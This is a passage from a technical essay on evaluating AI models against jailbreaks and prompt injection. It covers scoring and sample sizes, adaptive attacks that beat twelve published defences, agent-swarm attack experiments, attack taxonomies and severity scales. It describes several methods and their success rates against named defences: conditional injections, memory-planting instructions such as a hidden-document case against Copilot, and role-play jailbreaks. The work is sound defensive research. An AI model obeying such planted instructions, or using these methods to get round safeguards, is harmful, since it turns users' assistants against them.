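Publishing an attack can change the score even faster. If someone posts online a successful L3 prompt for the closed model that scored 81, people who know nothing about the model can paste it, which makes it an L2 attack. If it still works 95% of the time, worst-case success at L2 rises to 95%. The weighted success rate rises to 0.6 × 95% = 57%, and the score falls to 43, or "Normal", without any change to the model.

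The formula also ignores nesting, meaning that attackers at higher levels can ask ordinary questions too. If only L1 attacks succeed, again 95% of the time, the closed model scores 62. Using worst-case success instead of the separate rates would lower the score to 5.

For these reasons a tester should publish the full profile, which is the worst-case success at every level. Readers can then calculate a score using whatever weights they think realistic. If the tester publishes only a score, readers can't work out the results at each level.

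Neither the score nor the profile shows whether the model is still useful. Under AI-STR-02, testers record how often the model declines to answer, but this "decline rate" doesn't affect the score, so a model that refused every question would score 100.

### How many samples a test needs

AI-STR-02 requires the measured success rate to be within 20% of the true one, in relative terms, with 95% confidence. For a success rate of 10%, this means an error of at most 2 percentage points. The usual formula for the number of samples is

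M = z² × R × (1 − R) / E²,

where R is the success rate, E is the permitted error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With R = 0.10 and E = 0.02, M is about 865. The table in the standard gives 643.

All 13 rows of that table fit z = 1.69 instead of 1.96. Somebody may have swapped two digits. A z of 1.69 corresponds to about 91% confidence, so a tester who uses the table will collect roughly a quarter fewer samples than the stated confidence level requires.

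The minimum numbers of samples are a bigger problem. The standard asks for at least 450 samples each at L1 and L2, but only 100 each at L3 and L4. With 100 samples and a success rate of 10%, the error is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) ≈ 0.059,

or about 6 percentage points either way. The true rate could be 4% or 16%, which is far outside the permitted 2 points. Even 450 samples leave an error of nearly 3 points.

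The overall score is more precise than the results for individual levels. If a closed model has a success rate of 10% at each of the first three levels, the minimum sample sizes give an error of about 2 points in the overall score, because L3 has a weight of only 20%. These samples are large enough to estimate the average but too small to show whether the model withstands L3 attacks.

The formula fails when no attack succeeds, because it then gives an error of zero. If the true rate were 3%, a test with 100 independent samples would find no success about 5% of the time. To claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts without a success. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual intervals for small tests and recommends other methods that are easy to calculate. It also points out that test questions are often related. One hundred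 prompts made from ten templates contain less information than 100 unrelated ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with people on the answers that attacks produce, and found that the judges did no better on average than a coin toss. Taking the best of many attempts makes false successes more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attacker with 100 tries has a 63% chance of at least one false success. The same paper suggests that some of the reported gains from repeated attempts come from such errors. Anyone who reports worst-case success should therefore have a person check the successes.

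### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The points above concern the rates for the attacks included in a test. The choice of those attacks can make a much larger difference, as Nasr and colleagues showed in October 2025 when they tested 12 published defences.

The defences were of four kinds. Three changed the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three trained the model on examples of attacks, and four put a separate classifier in front of the model. The last two relied on something the attacker was not supposed to know. One of these, MELON, runs an agent a second time without the user's real request. If the agent still takes the same actions, the instructions for them must have come from the material it read.

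Nasr and colleagues used four types of attack, all of which propose inputs, score the results, keep the promising ones and try again. The first type followed gradients, and they used it on only one defence. In the second, a language model learned from trial and error how to attack. In the third, a language model repeatedly rewrote earlier attempts, using the target's responses as feedback. People carried out the fourth. The researchers checked the successes by hand to make sure that no attack had merely exploited the scoring. During development, one program had done this by repeating a phrase many times.

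Eight of the defences faced the rewriting attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent with tools such as email reads material that contains planted instructions. One of the eight, MetaSecAlign, is itself a specially trained model. The other seven can be added to any model, and these were their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
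|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (marks off parts of the text) | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 5% to 96%. The remaining four defences faced different attacks on different benchmarks. The success rate reached 98% against a defence that optimises the system prompt and 100% against Circuit Breakers. The other two defences failed in every case the researchers tried.

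The fixed attack was of little use even for ranking defences. Against GPT-5 Mini, it never succeeded, with or without a defence. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one. A developer who had run only the fixed attack might have concluded that GPT-5 Mini needed no defence.

PIGuard did best with Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. When the adaptive attack succeeded, it needed a median of 46 queries against PIGuard, compared with 13 against the undefended model. A program can send 46 queries in minutes, so the extra queries would hardly change an attack's level, though they might give account monitoring more queries to examine.

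The human attackers, more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes, together broke all 40 challenges. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the rewriting program had also attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. This comparison favours the people because it counts the best result from a crowd against one run of a program. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

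The contest also shows that a defence can have a low average attack success rate and still be broken. In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. That reduction matters to a developer worried about casual attackers, but for one worried about a single determined attacker, what matters is that some submissions still succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues do not claim that every possible defence fails. They left out systems in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted material, because their attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the scenarios. Such systems can do fewer kinds of task.

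### Replies and new tests in 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven of the same 12 defences on two small open models and found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Averaged over the defences, the success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones on one model, and by 11.5 percentage points on the other. Different models and a less thorough search may each explain part of the difference. If the search was the reason, Nasr and colleagues' higher rates are closer to the worst case.

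*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detectors that work in different ways, so that an attacker has to evade all of them at once. Adding a detector can't make the attacker's task easier, but it may make it only slightly harder. If two detectors each miss 10% of a fixed list of attacks, and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. But an adaptive attacker isn't limited to that list and can search for inputs that both detectors miss. Nasr and colleagues combined several filters and still got past them.

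*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine arrangements of defences against an AI attacker that tried, over hundreds of rounds, to make models reveal secrets. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user received it. It let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. This is a strong result for a narrow goal. A program can look for a known secret, but it can't look for every sentence that would help someone make a weapon, because there is no list of them all.

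*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the clearest measurements of how an attack's success depends on the attacker. Sixteen AI agents worked on each of 100 prompt injections, sharing notes and a ranking of their best attempts. Together they could send the target up to 320 queries. The goal was always a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording health data while the user was booking a tutor. The table gives the success rate within the first 150 queries, with attackers ordered from least to most capable.

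| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

A tester who had stopped at the third attacker would have reported that nothing works against Gemini 4 Argon. The fourth attacker succeeded 13% of the time with 150 queries and 34% with all 320. With a threshold of 20%, the model withstands this attacker at 150 queries but fails at 320, so a resistance level has to be stated with a query budget.

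In two cases the second attacker succeeds less often than the first, with success falling from 21% to 18% and from 24% to 23%. These are differences of three scenarios and one scenario out of 100, which could easily be chance. A reversal is a reason to suspect the search only when it is larger than the sampling error.

Two other experiments by Kurakin and colleagues show how much small changes to the attacker's situation can affect its success rate. When the agents could read the target's reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 8% of the time instead of never. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any prepared strategies, it succeeded 65% of the time, but 95% if it could save what had worked and use it in later scenarios. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), by contrast, the attacker starts afresh on every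 page and has ten rounds, so a defence that does well there has been tested only against an attacker that learns nothing from one page to the next.

Kurakin and colleagues' results may overstate the danger to users. A model might resist a harmful instruction more firmly than a harmless one, and the researchers switched off the Gemini defences that work outside the model. With those defences on, a variant of the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries.

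### Whether the attacker knows the defence

An attack can adapt to a defence with or without information about how it works. Nasr and colleagues first ran an attack program against the defence MELON without giving it any information about the method. Using only the results it observed, the program succeeded 76% of the time on one model. With full details of the MELON paper and its implementation, it succeeded 95% of the time. The people in the contest weren't told that there might be a defence.

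Carlini and colleagues would count only results against an informed attacker. Security engineers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. They regard tests with an unaware attacker as a bare minimum that gives no evidence about later attacks. A defence may keep a secret only if the owner can easily replace the secret after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A password meets both conditions, but a classifier's design doesn't, because the developer would have to build another classifier once the design was known.

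A ranking by capability has reason to include unaware attackers too, because most people who paste a prompt know nothing about the defence, and learning about it takes access or effort, both of which count towards a level. A tester can report success rates for both informed and unaware attackers at each level. The informed rate can't be lower, because an informed attacker can always ignore what they know. If the defence is public, everyone is assumed to know about it, and only the informed rate is relevant. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) uses an informed attacker, who knows the monitor's policy, in its protocol for testing monitors that check an agent's actions. A success rate near zero counts as evidence for the monitor only if the attack was strong and optimised against it.

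Results at level 1 can go out of date quickly, because beginners who can't adapt prompts themselves can paste ones that experts have adapted. Once an expert posts a new jailbreak, worst-case success at level 1 may jump from 2% to 90%, and the resistance level then drops to 0 in one day. A level 1 test that uses last year's prompts therefore doesn't show how well the defence resists beginners now.

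Passing a test shows only that a defence limits the success of the attacks in that test. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats 100% minus the success rate as an estimate of robustness relative to a fixed family of attacks and a fixed procedure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists what a report should include so that readers can tell what the family was: whether the attacks were adapted to the defence, how many attempts and turns they had, how well the judge agreed with people, which version of the model the attacks targeted, and how often the defended model refused harmless requests.

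A claim that meets these demands states more than "resistance level 2". It might read: "The June version of the model has resistance level 2 for questions about weapons, at a threshold of 5%. We tested six attack methods, adapted by people who knew the defence, with up to 320 queries per question, and checked successes by hand." Another team could try to disprove this claim by testing a seventh method.

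## Levels compared with schemes of many dimensions

A capability level describes what an attacker has, not what they do. Two attacks at the same level can work in unrelated ways, and a defence that stops one may have no effect on the other. A team looking for a new attack method therefore needs more than the level to decide whether a method differs from those it already has. In 2026, several groups published schemes that record more about each attack, such as how it works, what it targets, or how serious it would be if it succeeded.

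### Jailbreaks sorted by mechanism

MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, sorts jailbreaks by how the prompt gets past the safeguards. Its taxonomy has four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*).

| Family | What the attacker does with the request | Categories |
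|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Rewords or misspells it but keeps its meaning | Edits for a single prompt; edits meant to work on many prompts and models |
| Encoding abuse | Hides it in a code, unusual characters or a rigid format | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt carriers | Openly tells the model to follow other rules | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | Surrounds it with harmless material or splits it into parts | Misleading context; fragments to assemble |

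Each attack is classified under only its dominant mechanism, out of 17. Two people who follow the rules should therefore classify the same prompt the same way, and nobody counts an attack twice. MLCommons can add new mechanisms without reclassifying old attacks, so results from different years stay comparable. MLCommons (2026) calls the taxonomy the backbone of its benchmark because it determines which attacks the benchmark includes and how people can interpret the results.

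The taxonomy has no category yet for a prompt that combines several techniques, none of them dominant. It also excludes multi-turn conversations, instructions planted in documents, and attacks on training. It assumes an attacker who can send one prompt and has no access to the weights, rather than grading attackers.

Researchers who sort attacks by mechanism don't all arrive at the same families. *Guarding the Guardrails* has seven: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. The MLCommons taxonomy has no separate family for persuasion or goal conflict, and data poisoning is outside its scope. Sorting by mechanism takes as much judgement as drawing the line between two levels.

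Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, used the taxonomy to choose 12 published attacks, at least one from every category. They put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain words and then rewritten by the attacks. They left one attack out of the results because their automatic judge couldn't handle it. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% under attack.

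The results by category are more useful than the overall rate of 18.7%, because they show a developer that role-play deserves attention first. Role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas 32.8%. Direct overrides, encoding tricks and both kinds of perturbation produced them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, hardly more often than the plain requests.

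Even a result for one mechanism can have several explanations. A model that can't decode an encoded request gives a harmless answer, which counts as resistance, but a more capable successor might decode the request and comply. Three of the five largest models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests, and Maple and colleagues can't tell whether the models recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or confused the judge.

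The judge's errors also cast doubt on the absolute figures. On answers that people had labelled, it flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. If those error rates held throughout the benchmark, the measured unsafe rate would be at least 37.9% even for a model that never gave an unsafe answer, but it was 18.7%. The labelled answers must therefore have been harder to judge than the typical answer in the benchmark, so the judge's error rate on the published results is unknown.

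### Nine properties of a prompt injection

A tree of mechanisms gives each attack one place. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, instead describe each prompt injection by nine properties with two possible values each:

- whether the instruction comes from a source that the system trusts;
- whether the attacker has split it across several inputs;
- whether the user can see it;
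- whether a reader has to decode or translate it;
- whether it takes effect only under a stated condition;
- whether it tries to change the agent's memory or settings;
- whether it concerns the same topic as the user's task;
- whether it changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content;
- whether it lets the agent complete the user's task.

The scheme includes a property only if changing it affects what a defence has to observe, where it has to intervene or what it can assume. Several properties depend on the user and the system as well as the text. For example, the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below" in a document is part of the content if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to follow the document's instructions.

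One of their real cases shows what the extra dimensions add to a level. A document about Albert Einstein contained hidden instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Copilot summarised the document as requested and asked whether the summary was helpful. Any reply from the user met a condition in the hidden instructions, and Copilot then stored a malicious rule in its memory, which affected later conversations. A defence that limits what untrusted documents can do may miss this, because the rule later comes from Copilot's own memory and looks trustworthy. A ranking by access would hardly distinguish this case from any other in which an attacker gets a document in front of a user.

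Only a few of the nine properties concern the attacker's capability. Placing an instruction in a trusted source usually requires more access than sending an email from outside, and splitting an attack requires control of several inputs. Chang and colleagues state that their categories are not a universal ranking of difficulty. For instance, a person looking at a web page would miss an instruction hidden in an invisible part of it, but a program that reads all of the page's code would not.

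The researchers used the properties to examine nine benchmarks. The 36 pairs of properties each have four possible combinations of values, which makes 144 combinations to test. Together, the benchmarks don't cover 19 of them, including 15 of the 36 in which both properties have their less common value. Having many samples doesn't help much, since one benchmark has 208,095 attack samples but only four scenarios.

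Six cases are enough to cover all 144 combinations, at least for an agent that supports every property. In the first case, all nine properties have their common value. Each property then has its less common value in three of the other five cases, with a different three for each property. This is possible because there are ten ways to choose three cases out of five. Any two of these sets share at least one case, and each contains a case that the other lacks, so together with the first case they produce all four combinations for every pair of properties. A benchmark that includes these six cases would therefore test every combination, though six cases can't show how *often* a defence fails.

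Pairs may not be enough, however. Chang and colleagues took 40 attacks from AgentDojo and had a model rewrite each one so that it had three properties at once: it took effect only under a condition, it concerned the user's topic, and it changed only the content of the agent's actions. They then ran the old and new versions against GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, with and without defences. None of the original attacks succeeded in any arrangement. The rewritten ones did:

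| Defence | Successes in 40 rewritten attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| MELON (runs the agent again without the user's real request) | 8 |
| DeBERTa detector (a small classifier) | 3 |
| PromptArmor (a model that removes planted instructions) | 3 |
| CaMeL (keeps planning separate from untrusted data) | 1 |

The properties may explain why MELON didn't help. An instruction that waits for a particular request does nothing in the second run, where that request is missing. A developer can work on that weakness, whereas "fails at level 2" would show only that a weakness exists. The experiment covered only 40 cases, though, and because the rewritten attacks all had the same three properties, it can't show which property caused a given success. The defences also differed in how much they interfered with the users' tasks. The agent completed 90% of them with PromptArmor, 40% with the DeBERTa detector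 and 27.5% with CaMeL.

### A list of 507 attack types

The most exhaustive approach is to list every attack. For *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers. They merged the 6,366 results into 2,521 distinct attacks and sorted these into 507 types. The types include 106 that no paper in the collection describes, which the researchers added because such attacks seemed possible.

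A list like this at least clears up confusion over names. GCG, the gradient-following program, appeared under 29 names in 376 papers, so anyone who counted names would greatly overestimate the number of different attacks.

Iyer and colleagues then arranged the types in a grid. Its four rows are the attacker's targets (harmful output, control of the system and its tools, private information, and disruption of the service), and its six columns are the kinds of technique. They checked which of the 24 cells three benchmarks cover. HarmBench covers four, all in the row for harmful output. AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, InjecAgent, cover the same two cells, both for planted instructions. Together the three benchmarks cover six cells, or 25%. No benchmark they examined tests disruption of the service, although one published attack of this kind made a model use 46 times as many tokens (pieces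 of text).

The 25% figure depends on how the researchers drew the grid. Five cells contain no attack type, including the one for stealing information through planted instructions, which AgentDojo and InjecAgent supposedly cover. This may be because the researchers count any attack that needs the model to act as taking control of the system, even if the action is to send out someone's data. The missing row for service disruption is a more reliable finding than the percentage.

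The 507 types don't include attacks on training. The grid also doesn't classify attacks by the attacker's skill or effort, so a pasted template belongs to the same type as one that took an expert a month to write.

### Severity scores

Other schemes rate how serious a particular jailbreak is. When Anthropic made its model Claude Fable 5 available again worldwide in 2026, it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. The aim is for developers and governments to describe such risks in the same terms. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step should be several times more serious than the last. The rating comes from four axes:

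- *capability gain*, how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- *breadth*, how many different attack tasks the same technique works on;
- *ease of weaponization*, how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack;
- *discoverability*, how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

An evaluator adds up the scores and converts the total into a level. If capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. Even a widely known jailbreak that anyone can use is therefore rated informational if the model's answers give attackers nothing new. Evaluators may raise the final level, for example if the developer can't fix the problem soon, but may not lower it. This prevents a company from lowering the level to make a jailbreak of its own model look minor, but it also means that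 nobody can correct the level when the formula sets it too high.

An upward correction is needed because a sum can give the same total to jailbreaks that differ in severity. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, the maximum, and 1 on each of the other axes, while another scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others. Both total 7, although the first gives experts something dangerous and the second gives beginners a little help with many things.

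Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find it then, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so a model that does the same adds nothing and the rating is CJS-0. Unlike CJS, which rates the help a model gives in finding a flaw, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software flaws, rates the flaw itself. Its base score for Log4Shell is still 10 out of 10, because the base score doesn't take account of changes over time.

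Two of Anthropic's axes score higher when an attacker needs less capability. Ease of weaponization is high when reusing the attack takes little skill and effort. Discoverability is zero when finding the technique takes months of specialist work, and at its maximum when the technique is public. When someone posts a secret jailbreak online, its capability level falls and its severity rating can rise, and both changes mean the developer should respond faster. Discoverability also depends on something other than capability, since a technique scores zero if a trusted researcher is keeping it confidential, however easy it was to find.

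Half the CJS axes measure ease, so it would be circular to use CJS ratings as evidence that easy jailbreaks are more serious. The DREAD scores for education had the same problem. Anthropic's scale at least separates two kinds of skill that people often confuse. Capability gain depends on whether the output helps cybersecurity experts, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise with language models.

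0DIN, which rewards people who report flaws in generative models, presents a severity score called JEF in *Quantifying the Unruly*. The score has no term for the attacker's skill. It measures how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects, how many kinds of forbidden content it works for, and how accurate and useful the answers are. Publishing the jailbreak changes none of these, so the score is steadier than Anthropic's, but it doesn't reflect how many people could use the jailbreak. The two scales can also rank jailbreaks differently. One that works only on the most capable model could be critical on Anthropic's scale but would score lower on 0DIN's because it affects a single vendor.

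### The three example attacks in three schemes

The table rates the three example attacks under WDTA's levels, the MLCommons taxonomy and Anthropic's scale. The ratings in the last column apply if all three attacks produce the same answer and that answer gives the attacker real help with a cyberattack.

| Attack | Level in AI-STR-02 | MLCommons mechanism | Ease and discoverability on the CJS scale |
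|---|---|---|---|
| A: pasted role-play prompt | L2 | Role-play and templates | Both high |
| B: long conversation | L2 or L3 | None, because it takes several turns | Technique public, but hard to carry out without practice |
| C: optimisation program on public weights | L4 | Perturbation, for the finished text | Program public, moderate effort |

If A, B and C scored equally for capability gain and breadth, A would probably be the most severe, followed by C and then B. C is above B in both orders, so this one does not simply reverse the levels. AI-STR-02 puts C at the top because the program uses the weights. Anthropic's scale has no axis for access, but C would probably still rank above B because running C takes less skill than carrying out B.

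The mechanism column does not rank the attacks. It shows that A and C work differently, so a defence trained on role-play prompts may do nothing against computed strings. It also lacks an entry for B, although people beat the defences of 2024 with conversations like B.

If the answer contained only what any scanner or search engine provides, all three attacks would be CJS-0, but their levels and mechanisms would stay the same.

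### Strengths and weaknesses of each kind of scheme

Levels are better for stating what a defence should achieve. "Withstands anyone with a chat window and a day to spend" fits in a contract or a regulation, and a buyer can understand it. With the nine properties, the equivalent is a list, which engineers can work with but which doesn't give a manager one number to approve. Chang and colleagues recommend that developers list the kinds of injection their product faces, and that makers of defences list the kinds they tested. An email assistant that reads messages from strangers and remembers them for months would have a much longer list than a tool that summarises one document.

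Schemes with many dimensions make it easier to see what a test left out. A level in principle includes every attack open to the attacker, but testers use the attacks they know, and a low success rate at level 2 looks the same whether they tried one kind of attack or eight. On a grid, the missing kinds appear as empty cells. The grid still can't show kinds of attack that its designers never thought of, and adding types by reasoning, as Iyer and colleagues did for 106 of their types, only partly solves this.

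Richer schemes also make failures easier to diagnose, as MELON and the role-play results show. A failure at a low level indicates how urgent the repair is, and the attack's mechanism suggests what to repair.

The number of tests depends on how finely the scheme divides the attacks. If a tester made 300 attempts for each part of a scheme, enough to support a success rate below 1% when none succeeds, the totals would be:

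| Scheme | Parts | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Four levels | 4 | 1,200 |
| Nine properties, all pairs | 6 | 1,800 |
| MLCommons categories | 8 | 2,400 |
| Grid of targets and techniques, cells with known attacks | 19 | 5,700 |
| List of attack types | 507 | 152,100 |
| Nine properties, all combinations | 512 | 153,600 |

The figure for levels understates the testing required, because an attempt at a level should use the best attack the attacker could find, and finding it takes a search. At 320 queries per attempt, the budget in the Google DeepMind experiments with groups of agents, 1,200 attempts across four levels would take 384,000 queries. A tester who runs a fixed attack from each category needs far fewer queries but learns less about an attacker who adapts.

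Few researchers have measured whether raters agree. For the list of 507 types, two people sorted the same 115 attacks and chose the same cell of the grid 86.1% of the time. Their agreement on the exact type was 0.70 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chang and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones on 1,049 cases. The labels matched completely for the two properties that fixed rules determine, such as whether the attack has several parts, but less well for whether an attack concerns the user's topic. The researchers treated booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, which another team might not. Chang and colleagues don't report how often two human raters agreed.

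Reviewers for the MLCommons benchmark judged answers rather than attacks, but their results are relevant to any score with several parts. Nine people rated 40 answers on whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it helps someone carry it out. Agreement was 0.54 on the first scale, 0.63 on the second, and 0.88 on the final verdict of safe or unsafe. An answer is unsafe if it gets the top score on either scale, so people can rate it differently and still reach the same verdict. A severity score with four axes might similarly produce more agreement on the level than on the axes. Two raters could then agree that a jailbreak is CJS-3 for different reasons and recommend different repairs.

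No comparable figure exists for capability levels, but the signs are not encouraging. One team rated the same attacks in opposite orders on two scales, and two research groups put AutoDAN in different access classes. Levels of access should produce more agreement than levels of skill because they are easier to check.

Mechanism is the most stable classification over time. A role-play prompt remains a role-play prompt however many people copy it, but its capability level may fall within hours. Severity on Anthropic's scale can rise when a technique becomes public and fall when ordinary tools become as capable. Mechanism is therefore better for comparing this year's defence with last year's, while a dated rating that changes with the facts is more useful for deciding what to fix today.

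### Mechanisms within a level

The two kinds of scheme describe different things, so a tester can combine them. The level states the attacker, and the list of mechanisms makes sure that the tester has tried every known kind of attack open to that attacker. Write Wₖⱼ for the success rate of the best attack at level k or below that uses mechanism j. If the list of mechanisms is complete, worst-case success at the level is

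Wₖ = the largest of Wₖ₁, Wₖ₂, Wₖ₃, …

The MLCommons benchmark is already close to one row of such a table. Its attacks cover the taxonomy's categories, and its attacker is always someone who can send a single prompt built with a published method. A tester who had tried only encoding tricks, direct overrides and perturbations would have reported a success rate of at most 14.9%, but role-play reached 35.7%. A claim about resistance should use 35.7% rather than the overall average of 18.7%, because an attacker who can send one kind of prompt can also send another. A determined attacker at that level would probably succeed more than 35.7% of the time, since nobody adjusted the benchmark's prompts to the particular model.

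Dividing a level into categories by mechanism leaves fewer queries for testing each one. A tester who has 320 queries per request and splits them equally among eight categories has 40 for each. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the strongest attacker did far better against the most resistant model with 320 queries than with 150, so a search that stops at 40 could miss most of what a patient attacker would find. It would be more sensible to try a few queries in every category and use the rest on those that show some success.

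The list also needs an open category. Testers who kept strictly to the MLCommons taxonomy would never hold a long conversation or combine techniques, and attackers do both. For agents, the nine properties are a better list than the jailbreak mechanisms because they include planted instructions that wait for a condition or stay in memory.

Publishing the list also lets developers train their models on the attacks in it. MLCommons publishes its categories but shows the particular attacks only to authorised reviewers. This makes it harder to train for the test, but outsiders can't check how much skill or effort the attacks took, which they would need to know to assign the benchmark a level.

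The combined table should leave out severity, because the choice of threshold already accounts for it. With four levels and eight categories, a full test at 300 attempts per cell takes 9,600 attempts, and many developers won't run that many. They can start with the level of the attackers they worry about most, test every category there, and add other levels later. If they publish the result for each category, readers can see which ones nobody has tested.
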